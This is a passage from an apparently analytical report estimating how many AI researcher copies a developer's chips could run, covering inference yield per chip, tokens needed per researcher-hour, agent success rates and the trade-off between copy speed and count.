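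SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded coding sessions, shows a larger difference between two open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which Quilici and colleagues place in the same range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5. At 50 tokens per second per user, a B300 chip processes 71,955 tokens per second with DeepSeek V4 Pro (SemiAnalysis, *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*) but only 6,083 with Kimi K3 (SemiAnalysis, *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*). The difference is 12-fold, although Kimi K3 is less than twice the size. Software probably accounts for a large part of the difference, because the Kimi K3 results date from August, only weeks after the model came out, while the DeepSeek tests continued until late September.

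These figures are mostly cached input. The median requests in AgentX have between 200 and 320 tokens of input for each token of output, which makes it possible to estimate the yield:

| Test | Model | Input per request | Output tokens per second per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, single requests | Kimi K2.6 | 8,000 | 440 |
| GB300, AA-AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27,000 on average | up to 700 |
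| B300, AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 90,000 to 140,000 at the median | 90–140 |
| GB300, AgentX | Kimi K3 | about 90,000 to 140,000 at the median | 10–16 |

The two AgentX yields are probably somewhat low, because a few very long answers raise the average output above the median. They still suggest that the 750 used in the opening example suits a model of about a trillion weights running agents with fairly short contexts. With long sessions and a model as large as Kimi K3, the software of August 2026 produced perhaps a fiftieth of that figure.

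### An estimate from training

A second method needs no information about the chips or the size of the model. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it in inference, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes. The model first processes the token as usual, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again. Suppose a cluster trains a model with N weights on D tokens in T seconds. It does 3 × 2N × D operations in total, or 6ND ÷ T per second. Inference takes 2N operations per token, so the same cluster could process:

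**Tokens per second = 3D ÷ T**

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. For example, a cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could process about 10 million tokens per second with it. This assumes equal utilisation, meaning that the chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed when training the model and when running it. The total includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. If the model reads eight tokens for each one it writes, the cluster would write about 1.2 million per second.

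Lukas Finnveden used this rule in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* to calculate a rough lower bound on how much AI work the world's chips could do. Finnveden assumed that a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's computing power at the time, or 10^21 operations per second. The amount of training data follows the Chinchilla scaling law, which recommends about 20 tokens per weight. That gives a model with 11 trillion weights, trained on about 220 trillion tokens. The same chips could then process about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

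Finnveden called this a lower bound because a larger training run would imply a larger cluster and more tokens per second, while a smaller one would leave most of the world's chips free to run the model. The argument assumes that training will continue to need about as much data as it did. If a future model could learn the same skills from a tenth of the data, a cluster that trained it in the same time could run only a tenth as many copies.

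Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, complicates the rule. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, so each token takes about four times as much compute as in inference, instead of three times. Attempts that the developer throws away use chips without adding to D. The chips may also work at a lower utilisation than when they train on existing text, because writing is decode. If D includes only the existing text and T covers the whole of training, 3D ÷ T will underestimate how fast the cluster can produce tokens.

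Finnveden counted "token-equivalents" to allow for feedback that takes a lot of computing to get. If the model must process the equivalent of H tokens to get one useful piece of training data, the training run needs H times as much computing, and a cluster that completes it in the same time can run H times as many tokens. In one of Finnveden's examples, a model with 100 trillion weights trains for three months on tasks an hour long, and its cluster could process about a trillion token-equivalents per second.

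The rule is less reliable for sparse models because the chips are unlikely to reach the same utilisation in decode as in training. Training processes huge numbers of tokens together, so each part of the model is applied to many tokens every time its weights are fetched. Decode might need thousands of simultaneous requests to achieve the same, and fewer requests fit when contexts are long. Finnveden's 20 tokens per weight also came from models that use all their weights on every token, and the best ratio for a sparse model may be different. The rule is most useful as an order-of-magnitude check for short contexts, and its estimate can be far too high for agents with long ones.

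### How the yield could change by 2030

Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to run a fixed model at a fixed context length will grow 3.4-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from added computing power, which the chip count already includes, so multiplying the chip count by the full growth rate would count it twice. The yield per H100e rises only to the extent that memory improves faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI put the growth of total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, which would raise the yield of memory-limited work about 1.2-fold a year. Its November figures for agentic inference, described earlier, imply nearly 1.8-fold. Over five years, the first rate would multiply the yield by 2.5 and the second by about 17.

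The performance of Nvidia's Rubin chips suggests that the faster rate is more likely. In Nvidia's own tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, the chips delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. The comparison was at 160 tokens per second per user, and the gain may be smaller at ordinary speeds.

Old chips can be almost useless for very large models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that, with Kimi K3 running at 107 tokens per second per user, a GB300 processes 11,814 tokens per second and an H200, an improved version of the H100, processes 70. The two chips differ by a factor of only about 2.4 in H100-equivalents. Part of the gap in throughput exists because developers have put little work into software for running Kimi K3 on older chips. This will be less of a problem for a fast-growing developer in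 2030, because most of its chips will be recent.

Software also raises the output of chips already in use. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks in which Nvidia's inference software doubled the throughput per chip at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output on one agent workload by 141%, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Gains like these cannot continue indefinitely on the same chip, because its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limit its throughput.

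Model design can reduce the extra compute and memory that long contexts require. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, three quarters of the attention layers in Kimi K3 appear to use a method that compresses all earlier text into a store of fixed size. In those layers, generating each token takes the same amount of work however long the context grows. The other layers still use an ordinary cache, and reusing earlier context requires keeping extra copies of the compressed store, which offsets some of the memory savings.

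Over time, developers also match the ability of older models with models that are cheaper to run. By Epoch AI's measure, Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and its price is similar to that of one of OpenAI's small models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, and more capable. If automated researchers follow the same pattern, then within a year or two of their arrival the same chips could produce several times as many tokens at a given level of ability.

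The most capable models are also growing, which reduces the number of tokens each chip can produce. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times as much computing power for training would use ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. The larger cluster could process only ten times as many tokens per second with the new model, so the number of tokens per chip would fall tenfold. Moonshot's largest model grew from 1 trillion weights in Kimi K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. If the first system able to do a researcher's job is one of the largest models of its day, it will probably produce the fewest tokens per chip when it first arrives.

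## How much inference an hour of research takes

An hour of a researcher's work could take from 30,000 to more than 10 million tokens. Nobody can measure this directly yet, because no AI system can do the whole job. Analysts have estimated it from the computing power of the human brain, the speed at which people think, and the number of tokens agents use on tasks of known length. OpenAI's reports on how much its researchers use agents allow a fourth estimate, in dollars.

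The brain and dollar methods lead straight to the number of chips one copy needs, which is t ÷ y in the formula.

### The computing power of a brain

This method assumes that a model needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. At 10^15 operations per second, an hour of a person's work takes 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights on each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations. An hour of computing at the brain's rate would therefore produce 6 to 36 million GPT-5 tokens.

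At its peak, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, as many as two brains. But Epoch AI assumed that chips running language models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. In its estimate for OpenAI in 2025, 480,000 H100e performed 10^25 operations a day. Matching that would take 116,000 brains, so about four H100e did the work of one brain.

If the brain figure is ten times too high, the same chips could run 1.2 million copies, and if it is ten times too low, only 12,000. Even with a precise figure, the number of copies would be uncertain, because a model might use fewer operations than a brain.

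### The speed of human thought

People think much more than they speak or write, so Epoch AI based its second estimate on a thinking speed of around 380 words per minute. That is 22,800 words an hour, or about 30,000 tokens. A copy that produced one token for each token of human thought would generate 8.4 tokens per second. The 60,000 H100e in the opening example could run more than 5 million such copies.

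This method's weakness is that it assumes a model's token is worth as much as a person's. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at that thinking speed. But on software tasks, GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would. Counting words also leaves out thinking that people do without words, such as picturing how a curve will bend. The figure of 30,000 is best treated as a low estimate for research.

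### Tasks that people have done against the clock

A better method is to give an agent a task that people have already done and count the tokens it uses. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. They defined a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

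Epoch AI based the opening example's range for GPT-5, 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's work, on METR's tasks. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, that hour's work cost $1 to $10. Epoch AI estimated a software engineer's pay for the same hour at $50 to $100.

An experienced researcher probably gets more done in an hour than the people METR timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares those people to a new hire or a freelance contractor with little or no prior knowledge of the project. Someone who knows the code would finish sooner. If that person took half as long, matching an hour of their work would take twice as many tokens, or 200,000 to 2 million. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the method does not measure how many tokens it takes to decide which research question is worth a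 month of work.

### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined the estimates from thinking speed and METR's tasks to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI's chips could support. It began with the number of tokens OpenAI could produce in a day, which it estimated in two ways:

- **From computing power.** OpenAI's inference chips performed 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
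- **From usage.** ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, which makes 16 trillion tokens. Sales to software developers might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch AI mixed the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It then divided this by the number of tokens needed to do a person's eight-hour day of work. At the speed a person thinks, a day takes 240,000 tokens, which gives about 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, a day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

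Epoch AI combined these results because it did not know how many tokens of human thought one GPT-5 token is worth. The resulting median of 7 million workers implies about 340,000 tokens per researcher-hour. That is well inside the range for METR's tasks and 11 times the figure based on thinking speed.

Epoch AI's count is equivalent to 2.3 million copies working around the clock, about 20 times the 116,000 that the brain-based method gives. Epoch AI described the brain-based count of 100,000 workers as around 500 times smaller than its own. Its figures give a ratio of 70, which is still too high because only the brain-based count assumes continuous work.

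This table puts all the counts on the same hours and the same 480,000 H100e:

| Basis | Tokens per researcher-hour | Continuous copies | Eight-hour workers | H100e per continuous copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computing power | 6–36 million | 116,000 | 350,000 | 4 |
| METR's tasks | 100,000–1 million | 0.8–7.9 million | 2.4–24 million | 0.06–0.6 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 340,000 | 2.3 million | 7 million | 0.2 |
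| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 26 million | 79 million | 0.02 |

The estimate of 7 million workers is probably too high for research agents. To produce 19 trillion tokens a day, 480,000 H100e would each have to produce about 460 tokens per second, which is realistic for short requests. In long coding sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced only about 90 to 140 tokens per second per H100e. At that rate, the same chips would support 1.4 to 2.1 million eight-hour workers.

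The estimate from computing power also counts the tokens a model only reads, whereas Epoch AI priced the tokens for METR's tasks as output. The mismatch makes the workforce look larger than it is.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's reports of September and November 2026 put a dollar value on its researchers' use of coding agents, based on the prices that customers pay. The figures rose very quickly:

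| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | H100s this would rent | 90th percentile, per day | H100s this would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | 0.3 | | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | 13 | over $7,000 | 146 |
| September | about $1,480 | 31 | about $11,200 | 234 |
| October | $2,400 | 50 | $23,000 | 479 |

The March figure comes from the investor Tunguz, and the August figures come from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October values and their growth since September, which together imply the September values. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, as a researcher.

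Emberson fitted a trend to the data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that pace, the median would reach about $10 million a day by October 2027, so growth will have to slow.

The conversion to chips assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour, or $48 a day. The rate Meta paid in late 2025 would be about $1.74 after the 30% rise in rental prices since then. At $2, the median researcher's $2,400 a day would rent 50 H100s running continuously. If OpenAI's costs are similar, it must use fewer, because its list prices include a profit margin. If half the price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5.5, it uses 25.

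These figures show how much inference goes to each researcher. The inference needed for an hour of research also depends on how much work the agents do, and OpenAI's closest measure of that is how long they run. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for August. The October average was 5.7 per researcher, or about 46 hours of agent time a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

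The $2,400 is a median and the 46 hours is an average, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a typical hourly cost for an agent. A small group of heavy users raises the average far above what a typical researcher uses. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among all OpenAI employees in June. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran several at once, for a total of about 71 hours a day.

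The published percentiles give a minimum for average spending. In October, the top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day each, and the next four tenths at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be $3,260 a day, or $71 per agent-hour. If spending follows a log-normal distribution, a common pattern when a few people use far more than the rest, these percentiles imply an average of about $11,000 a day and $250 per agent-hour. Both calculations assume that the spending and running-time figures cover the same people and agents.

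Even $71 is much more than an agent's writing would cost at 2025 prices. An agent that writes 60 tokens per second produces 216,000 tokens in an hour, which would cost about $2 at GPT-5's price. The rest presumably pays for the text that agents read and for more expensive models. Johnston and colleagues' June study also counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses as running time, including waits for programs to run, when the agent writes nothing.

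### What an hour of useful work costs

A survey in OpenAI's November report can be used to estimate the cost per hour of useful work instead of per hour of running time. The median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If that respondent is right about the agents' value, 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 people without them. Each remaining person's agents then do two thirds of a researcher's work, or 5.3 hours in an eight-hour day. At $2,400 a day, that comes to $450 per researcher-hour.

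At $2 per H100-hour, $450 rents 225 H100s for an hour, or about 110 if half the price is profit. By this estimate, one copy working at human pace would need over a hundred H100e. The brain method gives four, and METR's tasks give less than one.

Much of the difference could come from the models. OpenAI's researchers use some of the largest models available, probably in long sessions. Kimi K3 produced only 10 to 16 tokens per second per H100e in such sessions. At that rate, 110 H100e would produce 4 to 6.5 million tokens in an hour, a few times more than the top of the range for METR's tasks. If OpenAI's models produce more tokens per H100e, the hourly total would be higher, but the number of chips would stay the same.

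The survey question was hypothetical, and it is hard to guess how a team would manage with 40% fewer people. Respondents may also have valued agents for helping them do better work, which a count of hours doesn't measure. The median spender and the median respondent are probably different people. The $450 figure is an average over everything researchers use agents for, including work that is barely worth doing. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI places no limit on how much AI its employees use, so researchers have little reason to economise. A developer that had to choose between running more copies and more experiments would probably spend less on each hour of research.

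### Failed attempts

The token counts above are for attempts, and many attempts fail. If an agent succeeds with probability p and someone catches every failure, then:

**Cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ p**

Out of 100 attempts, 100 × p succeed, and those successes have to cover the cost of all 100. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help, as reported by EconoTimes, give these multipliers:

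| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Attempts per finished task | Success in October | Attempts per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 4.3 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 7.7 | 35% | 2.9 |

The multiplier also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means 1.3 attempts per finished task. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models, which means four attempts.

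The improvement since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned to delegate only the work that suits agents, the inference needed for an average hour of research has fallen less than the table suggests.

The formula assumes that failed and successful attempts use the same number of tokens. If a failed attempt uses r times as many tokens as a successful one, the multiplier becomes 1 + r × (1 − p) ÷ p. Failures may use more tokens because an agent that gets stuck may keep trying until someone stops it. At a success rate of 46%, failures that use twice as many tokens raise the multiplier from 2.2 to 3.3. If failures happen early and use half as many tokens as successes, the multiplier is 1.6.

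Retrying also works only if a second attempt has a fair chance of success. The 46% success rate could mean that agents always complete the same 46% of tasks and never the rest. Trying each task once would still take 2.2 attempts per finished task, but retrying would never finish the other 54%. Real tasks probably fall between this extreme and the case in which every attempt has the same chance of success.

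### Checking and supervision

A person or a separate AI has to check whether each attempt succeeded. If a person spends 15 minutes on each check, a finished two-to-four-hour task takes 33 minutes of human time, because it needs 2.2 attempts on average. A finished four-to-eight-hour task takes 43 minutes. If an AI does the checking, the inference per finished task is the inference for one attempt and its check, divided by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

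A checker that accepts failed attempts makes research appear to take less inference than it does. Suppose it accepts a fifth of the failures. At a success rate of 46%, it would accept 57% of all attempts, or one in every 1.8 instead of one in every 2.2. But 19% of the accepted results would be wrong, and each correct one would still take 2.2 attempts. In research, a wrong result can also waste later experiments that depend on it.

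According to OpenAI, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. The October figures count only successes without help, so they exclude tasks where the agent needed only a hint. In an automated research team, those hints would have to come from another copy of the model. If one copy supervised nine others full time, the team would use about 11% more tokens for the same work, assuming that supervisors use as many tokens as workers. That would be worthwhile if the hints raised the success rate from 46% to at least 52%.

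Anthropic's data also reflects supervised work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

### Longer tasks and more capable agents

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so an hour of finished work costs more in a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a simple model that fits METR's tasks. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length L is:

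**p = 2^(−L ÷ h)**

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of about three hours, so they should have succeeded on 21% of tasks of about six hours, but they succeeded on 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. These agents therefore did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, although researchers may also delegate long tasks only when they expect them to go well.

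In March, an hour of finished work took 77% more attempts in the longer tasks than in the shorter ones. In October, it took 31% more. More capable agents seem to have reduced both the extra attempts that longer tasks need and the attempts lost to failure overall.

Dividing long tasks into parts can save tokens. If agents use the same number of tokens per hour of human work regardless of task length, finishing a six-hour task in one piece at a 35% success rate takes an average of about 17 hours' worth of tokens. Splitting it into two three-hour parts, each with a 46% success rate, reduces that to about 13 hours' worth. Splitting only works if someone can check the first part before the second begins, which is easier for software than for a research idea whose value becomes clear only at the end.

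Long tasks also require more reading. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens of text at every step, and each request includes all the earlier text. The agent will have sent about 5 million tokens of input after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200, although the text is only twice as long. With caching, most of this reading takes little compute, and an agent can also replace old text with a summary. Without such measures, each hour of a task would take more compute than the one before.

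There is less evidence on whether better models need more or fewer tokens for the same work. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That increase mostly reflects people delegating more work to agents. OpenAI's explanations for the rise in spending include greater activity, more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. Without a count of finished work, we cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the cost of an hour.

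Measuring human time is also becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Estimating tokens per researcher-hour from a month-long task would require paying skilled people, preferably several, to spend a month on it, and the model would probably be out of date by the time they finished.

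### A range for 2030

Epoch AI's median of 340,000 tokens per researcher-hour is a reasonable starting point. Adjusting it for the October success rates gives 740,000 to 970,000 tokens. This range is only a rough guide because it combines the token use of a 2025 model with the success rates of 2026 models, but it supports the million tokens in the opening example as a middle estimate.

The true figure could be much lower. A system that can do a researcher's job would fail about as often as a person does, so most of the failure adjustment would disappear. If it also used tokens as sparingly as GPT-5 did on the easiest of METR's tasks, an hour of research would take about 100,000 tokens.

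The number of tokens could also be much higher. OpenAI's spending suggests at least 4 million per researcher-hour, even for a model with a yield as low as Kimi K3's. Today's agents also don't do some of the hardest parts of the job. OpenAI's agents spend a minimal fraction of their tokens on high-level planning, and researchers there still complain about the agents' judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, though they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If good judgment requires exploring many ideas and discarding most of them, 10 million tokens per researcher-hour is plausible.

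Using 100,000 to 10 million tokens an hour means t is between 28 and 2,800 tokens per second. At 2,800, the developer in the opening example could run 16,000 copies instead of 160,000. The high end probably also involves a large model with long contexts, which would lower the yield and reduce the number of copies further.

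## More copies or faster copies

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. In Dean's calculation for *AI 2027*, making copies five times faster reduces the chips' total output by only 13%, but making them 30 times faster reduces it by 93%.

### What limits the speed of a copy

In a larger batch, more copies share each read of the model's weights, but each copy writes more slowly because the chips have more stored context to read at each step. Copies run slowest when the batch fills the memory. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a peak bandwidth of 3.3 TB per second, so by Erdil's calculation it takes about 24 milliseconds to read everything it holds, and each copy in a full batch writes about 41 tokens per second. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found that commercial services ran leading models at similar speeds, between 30 and 60 tokens per second.

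To make copies faster, a developer uses smaller batches and spreads the weights over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data they send. Erdil's simplified model is:

**Time per token = exchanges × delay × 2 × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)**

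N is the number of chips that share one copy of the weights. The delay is the time a message takes to pass between two chips, about a millionth of a second. A standard model needs four exchanges per layer, one after another, so Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers and 140 GB of weights, needs 320 for each token. On H100s, the formula gives:

| H100s sharing the model | Time on exchanges | Time reading weights | Tokens per second |
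|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Running the model on 26 chips instead of 2 makes it five times faster. Beyond 26 chips, the extra data exchanges between chips take more time than the extra memory bandwidth saves, and the model slows down.

In this simplified model, the fastest arrangement uses only about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient one. The gap can be far larger in real systems, because exchanging data takes longer when the batch is bigger, so developers who want speed favour very small batches. In Erdil's full model, which includes this effect, eight H100s serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at 61 tokens per second each. The highest speed it allows for Llama is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single user. Doubling the speed this way cuts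 each chip's output from about 440 tokens per second to 2.5.

### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean worked out the trade-off for a hypothetical inference chip that a leading developer might have in 2027. The chip counts as 100 H100e and has 17.8 TB of memory, which it reads at 720 TB per second. It runs a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each. Each copy of the model keeps 20,000 tokens of context.

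The number of copies is highest when each chip holds the whole model. The weights take 5 TB and Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for stored context, enough for 440 copies. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 copies. At each step, a chip takes 22 ms to read the weights and stored context, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

To make the copies as fast as possible, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. They read 5.3 TB at each step, and their combined bandwidth is 7,200 TB per second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second. A thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls about 15-fold, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because each group of chips spends nearly all its time reading weights for only ten copies.

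Dean expected developers to choose something in between. The forecast for the first quarter of 2027 has 300,000 copies, each running at 230 tokens per second, on 4,000 chips. These numbers fit if every group of four chips shares a model and serves 300 copies. Each group reads 5 TB of weights and 7.5 TB of context per step, and its bandwidth of 2,880 TB per second allows 230 steps a second.

| Chips per model | Copies per model | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
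|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle setting loses little output because the chips still read more context than weights. This report adds a case, calculated with the same method, that has ten chips and 100 copies per model. In that case, copies reach 960 tokens per second and the chips keep almost half their output. Increasing the speed from 960 to 1,350 tokens per second makes each copy 40% faster but cuts total output by a factor of seven, so a developer would have to value speed very highly to choose it.

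### Checking the calculation

Dean counted the time the chips spend reading memory but left out the time they spend on arithmetic. Writing one token with 10 trillion weights takes about 20 trillion operations, so the middle setting's 69 million tokens per second need 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second. If the chips do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, 4,000 of them can do at most 1.6 × 10^21 operations per second. The middle setting therefore needs about 86% of their peak, and the slow setting needs 99%.

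Real systems don't reach such levels. Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs gave 65% of peak arithmetic speed, and Erdil assumes chips can sustain at most 70%. At 65%, each copy would write 173 tokens per second in the middle setting and 30 in the slow setting. The use of 4-bit arithmetic also matters. Dean's worked example uses it, but the forecast's table lists the model as 8-bit. With 8-bit arithmetic, the middle setting would need 172% of the chips' peak speed, which is impossible.

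Including the limit on arithmetic lowers the total but strengthens the case for moderate speed. At 65% of peak arithmetic throughput, 1,000 chips produce 13 million tokens per second in both the slow and middle settings, because arithmetic limits both. Copies in the middle setting are then almost six times faster than in the slow one, with the same total output.

The calculation also depends on compressing the stored context, which Dean does not spell out. The model has 250 layers, and each layer stores 50,000 numbers for a token's keys and another 50,000 for its values. A context of 20,000 tokens therefore takes 500 billion numbers, or 250 GB at half a byte each. But the 440 copies on each chip share 11 TB, which leaves only 25 GB per copy, a tenth of what each needs. Without compression, 1,000 chips could hold only 44,000 copies.

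Tenfold compression is realistic. In Mistral Large 2, one of Erdil's examples, groups of 12 attention heads share the same keys and values, so the model stores a twelfth as many as it would without sharing. Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values further, to about 35 kilobytes per token of context. Dean's much larger model has 1,250 kilobytes per token even after the tenfold compression, so the chips could probably run more copies of it than the forecast suggests if its designers used Kimi K2.6's method.

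Other assumptions are more generous. The table shows how the speed of 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips changes when a single assumption changes:

| Assumption | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|
| As Dean published it | 230 |
| Chips reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed | 173 |
| Chips have the GB200's bandwidth per H100e (3.3 TB per second instead of 7.2) | 107 |
| Exchanges between chips take as long as on H100s | 90 |
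| Chips reach 30% of peak memory bandwidth | 69 |
| Copies keep 140,000 tokens of context instead of 20,000 | 50 |

The 30% is from Epoch AI's fit, and 140,000 tokens is close to the median request length in the Claude Code sessions SemiAnalysis recorded. With both changes, each copy would write only 15 tokens per second. Speculative decoding would recover part of the lost speed.

The fast setting depends most on hardware that does not exist yet. Dean assumed that communication between the ten chips would not slow them down. With 250 layers and four exchanges per layer, the chips must complete 1,000 exchanges in sequence for each token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than 0.74 microseconds, even if reading memory took no time. Erdil puts the minimum on H100s at 6.8 microseconds, which limits this model to 147 tokens per second before speculative decoding.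 Some model designs need only two exchanges per layer, which would double the limit.

The forecast's summary implies 2.6 times as much total output as its detailed table. In the summary, Dean predicts about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words (about 670 tokens) per second. The table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the same quarter. By then in the scenario, the model has shrunk to 2 trillion weights and the developer has 10,000 chips for automated researchers. The table's output would take 26% of those chips' 4-bit peak, and the summary's would take 67%. Neither is clearly impossible, but the table leaves room for the losses described above, while the summary leaves almost none.

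### What faster service costs in 2026

Developers now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's fast mode runs its Claude models in a configuration that favours speed over cost, without changing answer quality. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists speeds up to 2.5 times the usual rate for $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at twice the price, with a guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second for 99% of requests.

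The premium for fast mode has fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that fast mode for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup.

If a doubled price means that each token takes twice as much chip time, the yield halves at 2.5 times the speed. The developer in the opening example could then run 32,000 copies at 2.5 times human pace instead of 160,000 at human pace, doing half as much total work. This loss is much larger than the 13% in Dean's calculation for a fivefold gain in speed. Prices are only a rough guide to chip time, though, because companies can charge impatient customers more than the extra speed costs to provide. Erdil could explain the speeds on sale in 2024 only by assuming that a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much to buyers.

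The fastest services run on chips built for inference. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 reaches 981 tokens per second on these chips. The next-fastest cloud service, which used graphics chips, was 6.7 times slower, at about 146 tokens per second, and the median service ran at about 43.

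Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with the memory on the processor itself. By Dean's figures, its WSE-3 can read 21,000 TB per second, over 2,600 times as much as Nvidia's B200, but it holds only 44 GB and costs $2 million to $3 million. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 would fill 12 WSE-3s, which would cost at least $24 million before adding memory for stored context. A rack of 72 B200s would cost about $3.6 million at Dean's prices and could hold the weights many times over. Wafer-sized chips are therefore an expensive way to run copies with long contexts, unless the extra speed is very valuable.

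OpenAI's prices for its newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cover a wide range. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a million output tokens cost:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

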